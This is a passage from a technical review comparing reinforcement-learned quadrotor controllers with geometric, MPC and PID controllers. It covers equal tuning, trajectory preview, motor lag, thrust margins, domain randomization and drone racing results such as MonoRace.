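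In *CA-AC-MPC*, Buo, Cammarota and colleagues (2026) have since removed most of that extra training time by rewriting the solver for graphics processors. Their version trained in 21 to 37 minutes, depending on its settings, compared with 16 minutes for a plain network on the same machine. In simulation, its best lap time was 4.98 s, against 5.32 s for the plain network. The best result came from a horizon of five steps. With ten steps, training did not converge, because the network had to produce a consistent set of cost weights for every step. The team has not yet flown it on a real drone.

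Buo and colleagues in Naples also had difficulty checking the Zurich results independently. The exact gate positions on the Split-S track are not public, so they reconstructed the layout from published drawings, with some uncertainty about the heights, and chose not to compare their lap times with the earlier ones. The released code for the original hybrid leaked memory until the computer ran out, and even after repairs it did not train reliably. Song and colleagues' data set, *Reaching the limit in autonomous racing* (2023), contains all 50 simulated trials of each method on both models, so anyone can recheck the simulated rows of their table. It lists no real flights by the two engineered controllers, so the paper is still the only source for the real-drone row.

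## Comparisons in which both controllers are tuned equally well

In the Zurich comparison, the engineer who had developed the contouring controller also worked on the baselines. Engineered controllers do not always get that much care. Kunapuli and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed studies of a different task, in which the quadrotor follows a planned trajectory, and argued in 2025 that researchers had given learned controllers advantages that geometric controllers lacked. They attributed this to the habits of the researchers' own fields, not to bad faith.

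### Objective, data and preview

The learned policies had three advantages over the geometric controllers: an objective, task data and a preview of the trajectory. A policy trains on a reward close to the test metric, whereas the geometric controller's gains were tuned by hand or taken from the drone's firmware, and nobody had optimized them for that metric. A policy may also have trained on the kind of trajectory it will fly in the test, whereas engineers prefer to tune a geometric controller near hover, where a bad gain is less likely to break the drone, and then keep the same gains for fast flight. Many policies also observe a list of upcoming waypoints. A geometric controller can use the same information through feedforward terms, but several of the baselines lacked these terms.

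Kevin Huang and colleagues' *DATT* (2023) is the only study in the survey where the policy had all of these advantages over its baseline. On smooth paths, the policy's average error was 0.049 m, compared with 0.098 m for a nonlinear controller. On zigzag paths that the drone could not follow exactly, the policy's error was 0.083 m, and the nonlinear controller crashed on all ten paths. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that lower gains might have prevented the crashes, but they expected lower gains to make tracking on smooth paths much worse.

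In three other studies, only the objective was unequal. Artem Molchanov and colleagues in 2019, Alberto Dionigi and colleagues in 2024, and Eschmann, Albani and Loianno in *Learning to Fly in Seconds* (2024) trained their policies on near-stationary tasks such as hovering and gave them no preview of the trajectory. The hand-designed controllers also had no preview and were not tuned on trajectories. Three more studies, including one from the Pennsylvania group, gave the policy every advantage but did not test it against a geometric controller.

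### What each advantage is worth

To even out the comparison, Kunapuli and colleagues used Optuna, a program that searches automatically for good settings, to choose eight gains for the geometric controller. The search maximized the same reward that PPO used to train the policy. Up to a constant factor, the reward at each step was

$$r = 15\,e^{-\|e_p\|/\delta} - 4\,|e_\psi| - 0.05\,\|e_v\| - 0.01\,\|e_\omega\|$$

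where $e_p$, $e_\psi$, $e_v$ and $e_\omega$ are the errors in position, heading, velocity and rotation rate, and $\delta$ sets how quickly the reward falls off with distance. A perfect flight averages 15.

The policy was trained and the geometric controller tuned on the same random Lissajous curves, smooth loops in which each coordinate follows a sine wave. Both controllers received the next ten waypoints. The geometric controller computed its feedforward terms from the differences between them, while the policy used them directly as input. Each test consisted of 1,000 simulated flights that began up to half a meter off the curve along each axis, with the drone facing any direction.

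The researchers then removed the advantages one at a time, using a quadrotor with a rigid arm whose tip had to follow the curve.

| Drone with an arm | Average reward | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, all advantages | 13.79 | 0.136 m |
| Geometric, tuned for hovering | 13.70 | 0.153 m |
| Geometric, tuned by hand | 13.49 | 0.167 m |
| Geometric, no preview | 11.94 | 0.318 m |
| Geometric, integral term instead of preview | 11.52 | 0.350 m |
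| Learned, all advantages | 13.62 | 0.117 m |
| Learned, no preview | 11.56 | 0.406 m |

Preview affects error far more than tuning does. Removing it more than doubles the geometric controller's error, while hand tuning adds about 3 cm and tuning on the wrong task about 2 cm. The learned policy depends on preview even more. Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that a difference between the controllers in any of these respects can make a comparison misleading, but in their survey only *DATT* gave the controllers unequal preview. The effect of preview is large enough to explain a twofold gap like the one in *DATT*, although the baseline there lacked only part of the feedforward. Kunapuli and colleagues did not rerun the earlier experiments, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

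Hand tuning may hurt performance so little here because the people doing it knew the controller well. Poor starting gains can hurt it much more. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (Dao, Nguyen and Le, 2026) compared only engineered controllers, in simulation, first with fixed gains and then with the best of twelve settings for each. A sliding-mode controller, which drives the error toward zero with an almost switch-like command, went from last place to first as its error fell from 1.105 m to 0.115 m.

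The sliding-mode controller's lead depended on the researchers having searched a wider range for one of its gains than for the other controllers' settings. When they used the same range for all the controllers, it only tied with PID on new test flights, at about 0.23 m. Giving each controller the same number of tuning attempts does not guarantee that all are tuned equally well, and there is no obvious way to equate a search over eight gains with the training of a network with a quarter of a million weights.

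### A smaller lead, and a disagreement between text and table

With all the advantages equal, the best controllers of each kind performed as follows.

| Vehicle | Measure | Learned | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quadrotor | Average reward | 14.20 | 13.45 |
| | Position error | 0.119 m | 0.158 m |
| | Heading error | 0.274 rad | 0.483 rad |
| Drone with an arm | Average reward | 13.62 | 13.79 |
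| | Position error | 0.118 m | 0.136 m |
| | Heading error | 0.487 rad | 0.405 rad |

Kunapuli and colleagues write that the geometric controller outperforms the learned one on the reward, and that this reverses earlier claims. In their table, the geometric controller leads only on the drone with an arm, by 0.17 points. On the plain quadrotor, the learned controller leads by 0.75 points, has a 25 percent lower position error, and is also better on heading. With 1,000 flights each, neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The learned controller therefore still wins a fair comparison on an ordinary quadrotor. On their project page, they say more cautiously that there is no clear winner.

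The averages also don't show that the policy closes a large initial error sooner but then settles slightly off the target, while the geometric controller is slower but ends up exactly on it. Which one has the lower average error therefore depends partly on the length of the test, because the approach makes up more of a short flight. The geometric controller's position errors on the plain quadrotor also vary much more between flights, with a standard deviation of 0.20 m, compared with 0.05 m for the policy. That standard deviation is larger than the controller's average error, which suggests that a minority of bad flights raises the average.

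### Catching a ball

Some tasks reward only a fast approach to the target. Kunapuli and colleagues simulated one in which a drone had to bring the tip of its arm to the right spot before a ball thrown toward it arrived. They trained one policy that observed the arm's tip and another that observed only the drone's center of mass, as the geometric controller did.

| Time available | Learned, observes the tip | Learned, observes the center of mass | Geometric |
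|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 s | 65% | 72% | 30% |
| 1.09 s | 100% | 75% | 37% |
| 1.53 s | 100% | 85% | 49% |
| 1.99 s | 99% | 94% | 97% |

The policy limited to the center of mass also did far better on the short throws, so a lack of information does not explain why the geometric controller did worse there. The researchers suspect its nested structure. The controller's position loop also responds in proportion to the error, so a 2 m error produces ten times the corrective force of a 20 cm error. Gains high enough to move the drone quickly across the room may be too high once it gets close to its target. A network is not restricted to a proportional response and can treat large and small errors very differently.

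On the hovering task for which the researchers had optimized both controllers, the policy that observed the tip had an average reward of 13.92 and the geometric controller 13.76, a difference of about 1 percent. On the shortest throws, however, the policy's catch rate was more than twice as high. Average tracking scores can therefore hide a difference that determines whether a drone arrives in time.

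### The small lasting error

Learned controllers are prone to steady-state error, the offset that remains after a controller has settled, and the reward is one reason. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) deals with rewards that subtract the square of the error. Under such a reward, the penalty for a 2 cm error is only a twenty-fifth of the penalty for a 10 cm error, so removing the last few centimeters adds little to the reward.

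Kunapuli and colleagues reduced this problem by shrinking $\delta$ from 0.8 to 0.1 during training, though a slight offset remained. The larger value helps an untrained policy find the target. The smaller value penalizes small errors more heavily, so a drone 2 cm off target loses 18 percent of the position reward instead of 2.5 percent.

Constant disturbances also cause steady-state error. Holding position against a steady wind takes a steady correction, and a controller that reacts only to the current error needs some error to produce that correction. PID solves this with its integral term, which keeps growing until the error is gone. A policy without memory has no equivalent, so researchers have added one. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) gives the policy additional outputs that feed an integrator. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement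 Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) uses a running total of the position error that slowly decays, so it cannot grow without limit.

Such additions may work in simulation and still fall short in flight. The learned controller in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) had no consistent offset in the simulator but developed one in the air. Its designers tried slower-decaying and pure integrators, separately learned integral gains, different rewards and training with disturbances. Some of these reduced the offset, but none removed it. They eventually corrected it outside the network, by estimating the offset and adding it to the target.

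The geometric controller also lacks an integral term, so it settles exactly on target only if its model of the mass and the forces is right. This weakness is mostly not visible in the Pennsylvania simulations, because most of them used a controller set to the simulated drone's exact mass. Dao and colleagues varied the mass and pushed the drone for six seconds with a force of about a fifth of its weight. Their tuned geometric controller had an error of 0.341 m, against 0.231 m for PID, and they point to the missing integral term as the likely reason.

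Eschmann and colleagues had already found in real flights that the learned controller did better than the geometric one at high speed but worse at low speed. They flew a 27-gram Crazyflie drone around a figure eight. At 15 seconds a lap, the geometric controller's error was 0.06 m and the learned controller's was 0.08 m. At 5.5 seconds the errors were about equal, and at 3.5 seconds they were 0.36 m for the geometric controller and 0.24 m for the learned one. This is one of the studies with an untuned baseline. Better tuning could only have helped the geometric controller, so its advantage in slow flight is secure, but some of the learned controller's lead in fast flight might disappear.

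*Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between a learned policy and a nonlinear MPC on a real drone whose propellers can swivel. The two controllers hovered with about the same accuracy. In wind and after pushes, the policy wobbled less and recovered faster, but settled farther from the target.

### Motors that respond instantly

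Most of the Pennsylvania tests used a simple simulator in which the motors deliver any commanded thrust instantly. The researchers also built a more realistic version, with motors that lag and saturate, and tested every controller in it.

| Tested on realistic motors | Average reward | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, trained on simple motors | 2.94 | 0.856 m |
| Learned, trained on realistic motors | 13.05 | 0.164 m |
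| Geometric, tuned on simple motors | 12.71 | 0.234 m |
| Geometric, tuned on realistic motors | 12.60 | 0.183 m |

The policy from the simple simulator became useless. Kunapuli and colleagues think it had learned to switch between extreme commands, which works well if the motors respond instantly. The reward did not penalize abrupt commands. Real motors need time to change speed. With the 30 ms time constant that Dao and colleagues assume, a motor completes only about half of a commanded change within one 20 ms control cycle. A policy that depends on reversing its torque at the last moment therefore reverses too late, overshoots and has to correct again.

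The geometric controller cannot learn this behavior, because its eight gains only scale a fixed formula. That inflexibility helped it here, although it had made the controller slower in the ball-catching test. The geometric controller lost some accuracy with the realistic motors and regained part of it after retuning. After training with realistic motors, the policy was again more accurate than the geometric controller, but by only 2 cm.

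Eschmann and colleagues trained ten policies in a simulator that included motor delay, and all ten flew the real Crazyflie, but none did when the simulator left out the delay. The policies also needed a record of recent commands, because the drone could not measure its motor speeds. Without that record, half of the policies managed the figure eight after a short training run, but none did after training ten times as long. The extra training seems to have fitted them more closely to the simulator.

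All these policies control the motors without a separate inner loop to correct the rotation. Song and colleagues' racing policy instead commands body rates and relies on such a loop to control the motors, which may help explain why it could fly a real drone after training on a simple model.

The policy's performance degraded less with wrong physical parameters than with wrong motor behavior. In the domain randomization test, its error stayed at 11 to 12 cm whether or not it had trained with variation in those parameters. A geometric controller tuned without variation had an error of 16.3 cm on the same drones. Tuning it for variation of up to 40 percent raised the error to 21.6 cm, since no single set of eight gains suits such different vehicles. The project page of Kunapuli and colleagues describes the geometric controller as more robust in this test, which contradicts the text and table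 of their paper.

### Matched tests against MPC

The Pennsylvania study did not include MPC, the kind of engineered controller that has come closest to learned policies in racing. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) compared MPC with reinforcement learning on five simulated control problems, using Optuna to tune both and the same cost function to evaluate them. One problem was to stabilize a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane near the ground. The MPC's model omitted the aerodynamic force caused by the ground's proximity. The MPC's cost was 4.07. PPO averaged 4.59 over five training runs, none of which beat the MPC, and a second learning algorithm failed to converge.

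Before any training, Schulte and colleagues had estimated how much there was to gain. They compared the ordinary MPC with one that knew every disturbance in advance and calculated the average saving,

$$\kappa = \text{average of}\left(1 - \frac{\text{cost with perfect knowledge}}{\text{cost with the ordinary model}}\right)$$

For the quadrotor $\kappa$ was 0.04, so even perfect knowledge would have cut the cost by only about 4 percent. Learning outperformed the MPC on only one problem, balancing a pole on a cart, where the MPC's model left out friction and an uneven track. There $\kappa$ was 0.98, and the errors followed a pattern that a network could learn. All five runs of the better learning algorithm beat the MPC, by about 8 percent on average.

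*How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) makes a less even comparison. It tests a learned controller against a PID controller and a geometric controller from the drone's firmware, both with their default gains. The PID controller held position best, followed by the learned controller and then the geometric one. The researchers note that tuning might have improved the firmware controllers.

*Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two MPCs with an adaptive policy that infers the vehicle's dynamics in flight. All three controllers get the same one-second preview, but not the same information about the vehicle. One MPC uses the wrong physical parameters, and the other is an ideal reference that flies without wind or sensor noise, so neither provides an equal comparison with the policy.

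Computing time can also make a comparison unfair, and simulation tends to favor MPC in this respect. Dao and colleagues simulated a sudden commanded jump of almost 3 m, which four versions of their MPC completed when the simulator applied each command instantly. All four failed when the simulation included solver delays measured on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Limiting the solver to 100 iterations per cycle fixed the problem. On the drone with swiveling propellers, the policy needed about 0.3 ms per command, whereas the MPC occasionally exceeded its 10 ms limit.

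### Following a trajectory and racing

These results are compatible with those from racing, where learning helped most when the controller was not given a trajectory to follow. When Song and colleagues gave their policy and an MPC the same tracking cost, the MPC tracked more accurately. Kunapuli and colleagues also set tracking as the objective, which is the task Lee and colleagues designed the geometric controller for. Because the score is mostly tracking error, the controller's gains can be tuned directly to improve it. In a race the score is lap time, and tuning a geometric controller's gains cannot produce a faster line than the one it was given.

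The ball-catching test falls between the two because it specifies where the arm must be and when, but not how the drone gets there. Among the tests with simple motors, it gave the learned controller its largest lead.

The Pennsylvania curves are also gentle by racing standards. Their amplitudes reach 2 m and their angular frequencies 3 rad/s, so the peak speed and acceleration along each axis average about 1.5 m/s and 3 m/s². By contrast, a simulated racing drone tested by Zhao and colleagues reached full thrust earliest and stayed there longest when its objective was gate progress, and used thrust more conservatively when its objective was trajectory tracking. The model and settings were the same for each objective. The geometric controller cannot plan for saturated motors, so a comparison on gentle curves, even with equal tuning, is weak evidence of how it would do in a race.

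## Flight tests at the limits of the vehicle

The curves in the Pennsylvania tests left the motors with spare thrust, but the fastest lap of a race track leaves almost none for corrections. If all four motors are at full thrust and the drone has to roll, it must slow two of them, which also reduces the total thrust. On the drone that Foehn, Romero and Scaramuzza (2021) flew in *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight*, each propeller produces at most 8 newtons. Cutting two of them to 6 newtons lowers the total from 32 to 28 newtons, a loss of one eighth.

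### Planning for a weaker drone

Foehn and colleagues planned for a weaker drone than the one they flew, which left some thrust in reserve for corrections. The drone's thrust-to-weight ratio was about 4, and they computed the trajectories for ratios of 3.15 and 3.3.

The reserve costs time, and a simple rule gives the price. In a turn on a fixed path, the acceleration a drone needs grows with the square of its speed. The sideways acceleration available is $g\sqrt{k^2-1}$, where $k$ is the thrust-to-weight ratio, so lap time should vary as

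$$t \propto (k^2-1)^{-1/4}$$

The planned lap took 7.14 s at a thrust-to-weight ratio of 2.5. From that time, the rule predicts laps of 6.09 s at a ratio of 3.3 and 5.81 s at 3.6, and the planner produced laps of 6.10 s and 5.81 s. At the drone's real ratio of 4, the rule gives about 5.5 s, so planning at 3.3 to keep thrust in reserve added roughly 0.6 s a lap.

The drone needed the margin because it strayed about 0.7 m from the planned path in flight. The researchers attributed the error to uncorrected delays, a drag model that others had verified only up to 5 m/s, and Betaflight's poor tracking of body rates. They called the choice of margin a risk-management problem, since a competitor who leaves less margin flies faster but crashes more often.

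Later engineered controllers used flexible schedules meant to recover some of the lost time. The controller in *Efficient and Robust Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning and Control for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2023) adapts the timing of the trajectory while the drone follows it. According to *Time-Optimal Online Replanning for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022), contouring control, which sets its own timing, uses all the available power even when the model is wrong. In the Zurich comparison, however, contouring control finished only half of its real runs.

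### Full throttle in Zurich

Song and colleagues trained their policy on the vehicle's full thrust range, with no thrust margin, and then built a drone to test the policy's limits. The drone weighed 0.52 kg and produced up to 63 newtons of thrust on a full battery. Its thrust-to-weight ratio of 12 was about twice the highest previously reported for such a platform.

The policy flew the Split-S track five times and completed all three laps each time. The drone reached 108 km/h, 12.58 g and 100 percent throttle. Its maximum thrust of 63 N can accelerate its 0.52 kg mass at about 12.3 g, so at its peak the drone was using nearly all the thrust it had. The flights show that a controller can work at full throttle without crashing, though five flights are too few to show that crashes are rare.

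The most informative flight was the third, which used an old battery. The battery's voltage fell much further under load than in the other flights, which reduced thrust. The laps became slower, but the drone still cleared every gate because the gate-progress reward does not require it to reach each gate at a set time.

This suggests that the policy uses the thrust engineers would hold in reserve and keeps its margin in time and in distance from the gate frames instead. It can ease off to make a turn and arrive a little later. A motion-capture system with 36 cameras measured the drone's position 400 times a second, which helped the policy fly close to the frames. With a less accurate state estimate, it would have needed more room.

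Both engineered methods failed on this drone when the researchers gave them a time-optimal path computed for it. The drone crashed under trajectory tracking, and under contouring control it could not get through all the gates, even after an expert had spent a long time tuning the controller at the track. The researchers do not report how fast either method could have flown the drone with a safety margin, so the size of the policy's advantage at this power is unknown.

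### Thrust that the firmware holds back

A learned policy can use only as much thrust as the lower-level software allows. In *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026) measured how much performance is lost under a conservative limit. The firmware of their drone, a 38-gram Crazyflie Brushless, caps the requested thrust at 0.73 newtons, about twice the drone's weight. They raised the cap to 0.92 newtons without changing the motors.

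The cap exists because a command can require more from one motor than it can deliver. When that happens, the firmware subtracts the excess from all four motors, which reduces thrust but keeps control of rotation, much as Betaflight does. This is more likely when the battery is low or under load, because its voltage drops. The firmware compensates by driving the motors harder, which brings them closer to their limit.

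The researchers modeled the battery, the compensation and the saturation rule in their simulator and used it to train three kinds of policy. The first used the standard cap and the second used the higher cap. The third used the higher cap and also received the battery voltage, smoothed over ten seconds.

| Policy | Error on a circle at 3.84 m/s | Time for a 20-lap race |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cap | 14.3 cm | 106.2 s |
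| Higher cap | 8.5 cm | 99.8 s |
| Higher cap and voltage | 7.2 cm | 95.2 s |

None of the 27 races ended in a crash. On an easier circle, at 3.36 m/s, all three policies had errors of about 4 cm, so the extra thrust mattered only where the drone was running out of it. Holding a circle of radius $r$ at speed $v$ takes a thrust of at least

$$T = m\sqrt{g^2 + (v^2/r)^2}$$

For a circle with a radius of 1 m, the required thrust is 0.57 newtons at 3.36 m/s and 0.67 newtons at 3.84 m/s. The faster circle uses more than 90% of the standard thrust cap, before accounting for drag and steering corrections.

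Raising the cap did not always help. At 4.08 m/s, the ideal thrust alone equals the standard cap, yet the policy with the higher cap and no voltage reading did worse than the standard one. Its motors saturated more in flight than in simulation, and Sánchez Roncero and colleagues have not established why. The policy that received the voltage tracked best at this speed too. In simulation, its tracking became much worse when a full battery was paired with voltage readings recorded from a depleted one, which is good evidence that the policy was using the voltage.

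### What a policy should command

Most racing policies output thrust and body rates and leave the motors to a PID or INDI inner loop. *SkyDreamer* (2025), a paper from Delft University of Technology on racing from camera images, describes this as an often overlooked constraint. The arrangement became standard because such policies transfer from simulation to real quadrotors more robustly than policies that command individual rotor thrusts, as Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) showed in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*.

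The researchers trained three kinds of policy with PPO, using the same network, the same observations and more than 600 reference trajectories. The first commanded a velocity, which a full control stack then carried out; the second commanded collective thrust and body rates; and the third commanded the thrust of each rotor. Two MPCs were the engineered baselines. The researchers tested everything first on the model used for training, then in a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics and a 20 ms delay, for which they had trained the policies with domain randomization. The average position errors below are for the fastest trajectory, which reaches 51 km/h.

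| Controller | Exact model | Realistic model with delay |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, velocity | 198 cm | 177 cm |
| Learned, thrust and body rates | 12.3 cm | 14.9 cm |
| Learned, rotor thrusts | 9.2 cm | crash |
| MPC, thrust and body rates | 3.9 cm | 7.5 cm |
| MPC, rotor thrusts | 1.2 cm | crash |

Velocity commands do not account for the time a quadrotor needs to tilt, so policies that output them command motions the drone cannot perform. Rotor thrusts describe the drone's limits exactly. Policies that output them had the lowest errors on this trajectory when the model was exact, but were also the first to fail when it was wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues labeled a type of learned controller "crash" if even one of its ten policies crashed.

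The MPC that commanded rotor thrusts also crashed, so learning was not the cause. When a controller commands thrust and body rates, an inner loop reads the gyroscopes and corrects the rotation many times before the next command arrives. A rotor-thrust command stays fixed until the controller replaces it, which the policies did only every 20 ms. On the real drone, a radio link added a 60 ms delay, and the researchers could not fly the rotor-thrust policies. The thrust and body-rate policies flew at more than 45 km/h, about three times as fast as earlier learned controllers. However, their error on the racing trajectory was 53 cm, compared with 20 cm for the MPC.

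The benchmark is stronger evidence against sending motor commands at a low rate and with a delay than against using motor commands at all, because a network small enough to run beside the motors avoids most of the delay.

### Replacing the inner loop

In *End-to-end Neural Network Based Optimal Quadcopter Control*, Ferede, de Croon and colleagues at Delft (2023) flew what they describe as the first end-to-end network on a quadrotor with no inner loop under it. Flights from one hover to another showed that a large part of the gap between simulation and real flight came from unmodeled torques, such as those caused by slight differences between motors or propellers. An inner loop cancels these torques, so a network that replaces it has to compensate for them itself.

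In *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues (2023) compared a network that commanded motor speeds with one that commanded thrust and body rates for an INDI inner loop, using a race as the test.

Near saturation, an inner loop of this kind no longer behaves in the way the policy was trained to rely on. INDI can correct the rotation only while the motors still have room to speed up or slow down. Once a motor reaches its limit, the loop cannot deliver both the thrust and the rotation, and its own rules determine which motor saturates and what thrust or rotation the drone loses. Those rules can determine whether the drone makes the turn, and the policy's outputs do not specify them.

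The training model made this harder to learn. The simulator represented the whole INDI loop as a lag, in which the actual body rates $\Omega$ approach the commanded ones with a time constant of 30 ms:

$$\dot\Omega = (\Omega_{\text{cmd}} - \Omega)/\tau_\Omega$$

The equation doesn't model the motors, so it can't account for motor saturation. To keep the policy out of the region where the equation fails, the researchers limited body rates to 3 rad/s and thrust to about 1.5 times the drone's weight. They based these limits on the fastest flight they could keep stable. Foehn and colleagues left a similar margin in their plan, but here the margin is part of a learned controller.

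The direct network had no such limits except those of the motors. Its simulator modeled the motors and used two small networks, fitted to flight data, to correct the modeled thrust and torque. In flight, the direct network also received the difference between the measured and predicted forces and torques, so it could compensate for the remaining model error.

Each network made five flights of six laps around a small four-gate track on a Parrot Bebop, a consumer drone with a flexible frame. In simulation, the direct network finished in 15.75 s and the INDI network in 17.14 s. In the real flights, they averaged 17.35 s and 17.40 s respectively, with best times of 17.09 s and 17.26 s. The 0.05 s difference between the averages is much smaller than the spread between flights with the same network, so the two were equally fast over the whole race.

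The direct network's five first laps, flown from a hover, were all faster than any of the INDI network's five. From the second lap on, the two networks were equally fast. Ferede and colleagues take this as a sign that direct commands help in rapid acceleration. The comparison also shows how much of the theoretical advantage can be lost when the model is imperfect. The direct network was 1.6 s slower in reality than in simulation, while the INDI network was less than 0.3 s slower. The researchers found that the real motors did not follow the simple lag in their model, which may explain part of the slowdown.

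### How much to vary the simulator

In their next racing study, the Delft group stopped measuring the mismatch in flight and relied on domain randomization. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained direct networks for two racing drones, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers, while varying every parameter of the simulated drone by 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent. They also trained a general network on ranges wide enough to include both drones. Each network then flew a figure-eight track for 12 seconds, three times, starting on a full battery and ending on a nearly empty one.

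| Variation in training | Gates passed, simulation | Gates passed, real drone | Average real speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59–60 | 8–13 | 7.0–7.5 m/s |
| 10% | 58 | 46–47 | 8.6–8.7 m/s |
| 20% | 58 | 48–49 | 8.1–8.2 m/s |
| 30% | 48 | 41–42 | 7.0 m/s |
| General network | 53 | 46 | 7.8 m/s |

The network trained without variation in the drone's parameters was the fastest in simulation but useless on the real drone. Some variation was essential, but more than 20 percent made the drone slower, because the network flies every drone in the range with the same weights and cannot rely on thrust that the weakest one lacks. The researchers added past commands, past states or even the true parameters to the network's inputs so that it could distinguish the drones, but none of these clearly helped. They found this unexpected and suspect that longer training or different settings might change the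 result.

The general network passed more gates on this drone than the network trained with 30 percent variation, although it was trained on a far wider range. On the 3-inch drone, it did worse than all the networks trained with some variation. The percentage of variation is therefore only a rough guide to how cautiously a network will fly.

Thrust accounts for only part of the gap between these networks and the fastest possible lap. An optimal-control program computed a lap of 1.07 s for the 5-inch drone, while the quickest policies took about 1.6 s in simulation and 1.9 s in flight. The optimal lap took 1.53 s when it had to pass through the centers of the gates, so most of the gap in simulation seems to come from the route. On a tight track the fastest line runs close to the gate frames, but the gate-progress reward favors the centers. The optimal lap ignores drag, so the real gap is somewhat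 smaller.

### The MonoRace controller

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) extended direct motor control to flight outside the motion-capture hall. Its drone weighs 966 g and estimates its position from one camera and an IMU. In April 2025, it won a race in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones and human champions. It reached 28.2 m/s, a little over 100 km/h, with thrusts of up to 7 g.

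The controller is small even for this field, with three layers of 64 neurons and about 10,000 weights, roughly half as many as Swift's. It takes in the drone's state, the speeds of the four motors and the positions of the next two gates, and outputs four motor commands. It runs 500 times a second on the flight controller, a circuit board with a 480 MHz microcontroller, while a larger computer processes the camera images. A command can go from zero to full throttle in one 2 ms cycle, although the motors take longer to respond.

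The researchers trained the controller with PPO in a fairly simple simulator. For most of the competition networks, they varied most parameters by 40 to 50 percent. They named each network after its best real time for the two-lap race: M16 finished in a little over 16 seconds and M23 in 23.

| Network | Variation in thrust coefficient | Variation in top motor speed | Speed cap in reward | Gate opening in training |
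|---|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | 15% | 15% | none | 0.55 m |
| M17 | 40% | 33% | none in effect | 0.45 m |
| M18 | 40% | 30% | none in effect | 0.50 m |
| M19 | 50% | 30% | none in effect | 0.45 m |
| M22 | 50% | 30% | 10 m/s | 0.40 m |
| M23 | 50% | 40% | 10 m/s | 0.40 m |

The real gates had 1.5 m openings. The simulator treats the drone as a point, so a smaller opening in training forces the policy to pass nearer the center, which leaves room for the propellers and errors in the state estimate. For M16, the researchers allowed the widest opening at all but two gates, which they narrowed to 0.45 m.

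The speed cap works through the progress reward, which for five of the six networks was

$$r_{\text{prog}} = \min\big(d_{k-1} - d_k,\; v_{\max}\,\Delta t\big)$$

where $d_k$ is the distance to the next gate and $\Delta t$ is 0.01 s. With $v_{\max}$ at 10 m/s, the policy can earn no more than 0.1 m of progress per step. Approaching a gate at 20 m/s then pays no more per step than approaching it at 10 m/s, and it raises the risk of the 10-point crash penalty. For M17, M18 and M19 the cap was 99 m/s, far above anything the drone could reach.

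To train M16, the researchers started from the finished M17 and replaced the reward's progress term with 30 points for each gate passed. An untrained network would learn little from such a sparse reward, but M17 could already fly the track and only had to learn to pass the gates sooner.

Randomization added to the effect of the cap. Maximum thrust is proportional to the thrust coefficient and to the square of the top motor speed, and is about 6 g at the nominal values. In M23's training, the weakest possible drone had half the coefficient and 60 percent of the motor speed, which gives 18 percent of that thrust, hardly enough to hover. The weakest drone in M16's training could still produce about 3.7 g. Such extreme draws are rare, but the cautious network had to allow for them.

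The researchers changed several settings at once while preparing for a race, so the table doesn't show how much each one contributed. M19 and M22 trained with the same variation in thrust and motor speed, but M22, which had the cap, was about 3 s slower. M19 was about 1 s slower than M18, with most of the variation raised from 40 to 50 percent. The cap probably mattered more than the extra randomization.

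The slowest network was also the most reliable, succeeding in 88.4 percent of its 43 flights. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of its mishaps to development work or hardware. The trade-off between speed and reliability is much harder to see in simulation. When they ran each network 100 times with all parameters varied by 30 percent, every network succeeded in about 90 percent of runs, and M16 succeeded in 94 percent. The simulator predicted real completion times well but not crashes, because it doesn't include the errors that arise when the drone's state is estimated from camera images. The slower networks probably owed much of their greater reliability to tolerating those errors better.

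Controlling the motors directly also led to overheating, a problem that an inner loop might have hidden. An early policy switched the motors almost exclusively between minimum and maximum. The researchers then penalized large changes in motor commands for the two fastest networks, weighting the penalty twenty times as heavily for M16 as for M17.

The same drone was not flown with an inner loop, so nobody knows how much of its speed came from removing that loop. The Zurich drone had reached full throttle with its inner loop in place, but it had motion capture and a policy that could hold it close to its limits with 100 commands a second.

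In the flight logs of M16's fastest lap, the measured forces, torques and motor speeds differed substantially from the model's nominal values. They stayed mostly within the range that 30 percent variation would produce but at times went outside it, and the drone still remained stable and finished. Bahnam and colleagues credit heavy randomization. This can be only part of the explanation, because M16 had the least randomization, with only 15 to 20 percent on thrust, top motor speed and part of the drag. A network that receives measurements of the drone's motion 500 times a second can also correct many errors that did not occur in training.

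## Races against human champions

Learned controllers are best known for their races against people. A race tests the whole system, since the drone has to estimate its own position, cope with an opponent and finish on the first attempt. It compares the learned controller with a human pilot, whereas the tests against MPC and geometric controllers compare it with a hand-designed one. Human pilots and Swift both command thrust and body rates, and a hand-designed inner loop controls the motors.

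Swift's races compared an estimator and a policy with a human pilot's vision, judgment and manual control. Both sides used the same inner control loop. Beating a pilot does not show that Swift would also have beaten a hand-designed controller.

### AlphaPilot

The first races for autonomous drones ran alongside a robotics conference from 2016 to 2019. Bahnam and colleagues report a top speed of 0.6 m/s in the first year and 2.5 m/s in the last. Performance improved sharply with AlphaPilot, a series of four events that Lockheed Martin and the Drone Racing League organized in 2019. Every team programmed the same drone, and the winner received $1 million.

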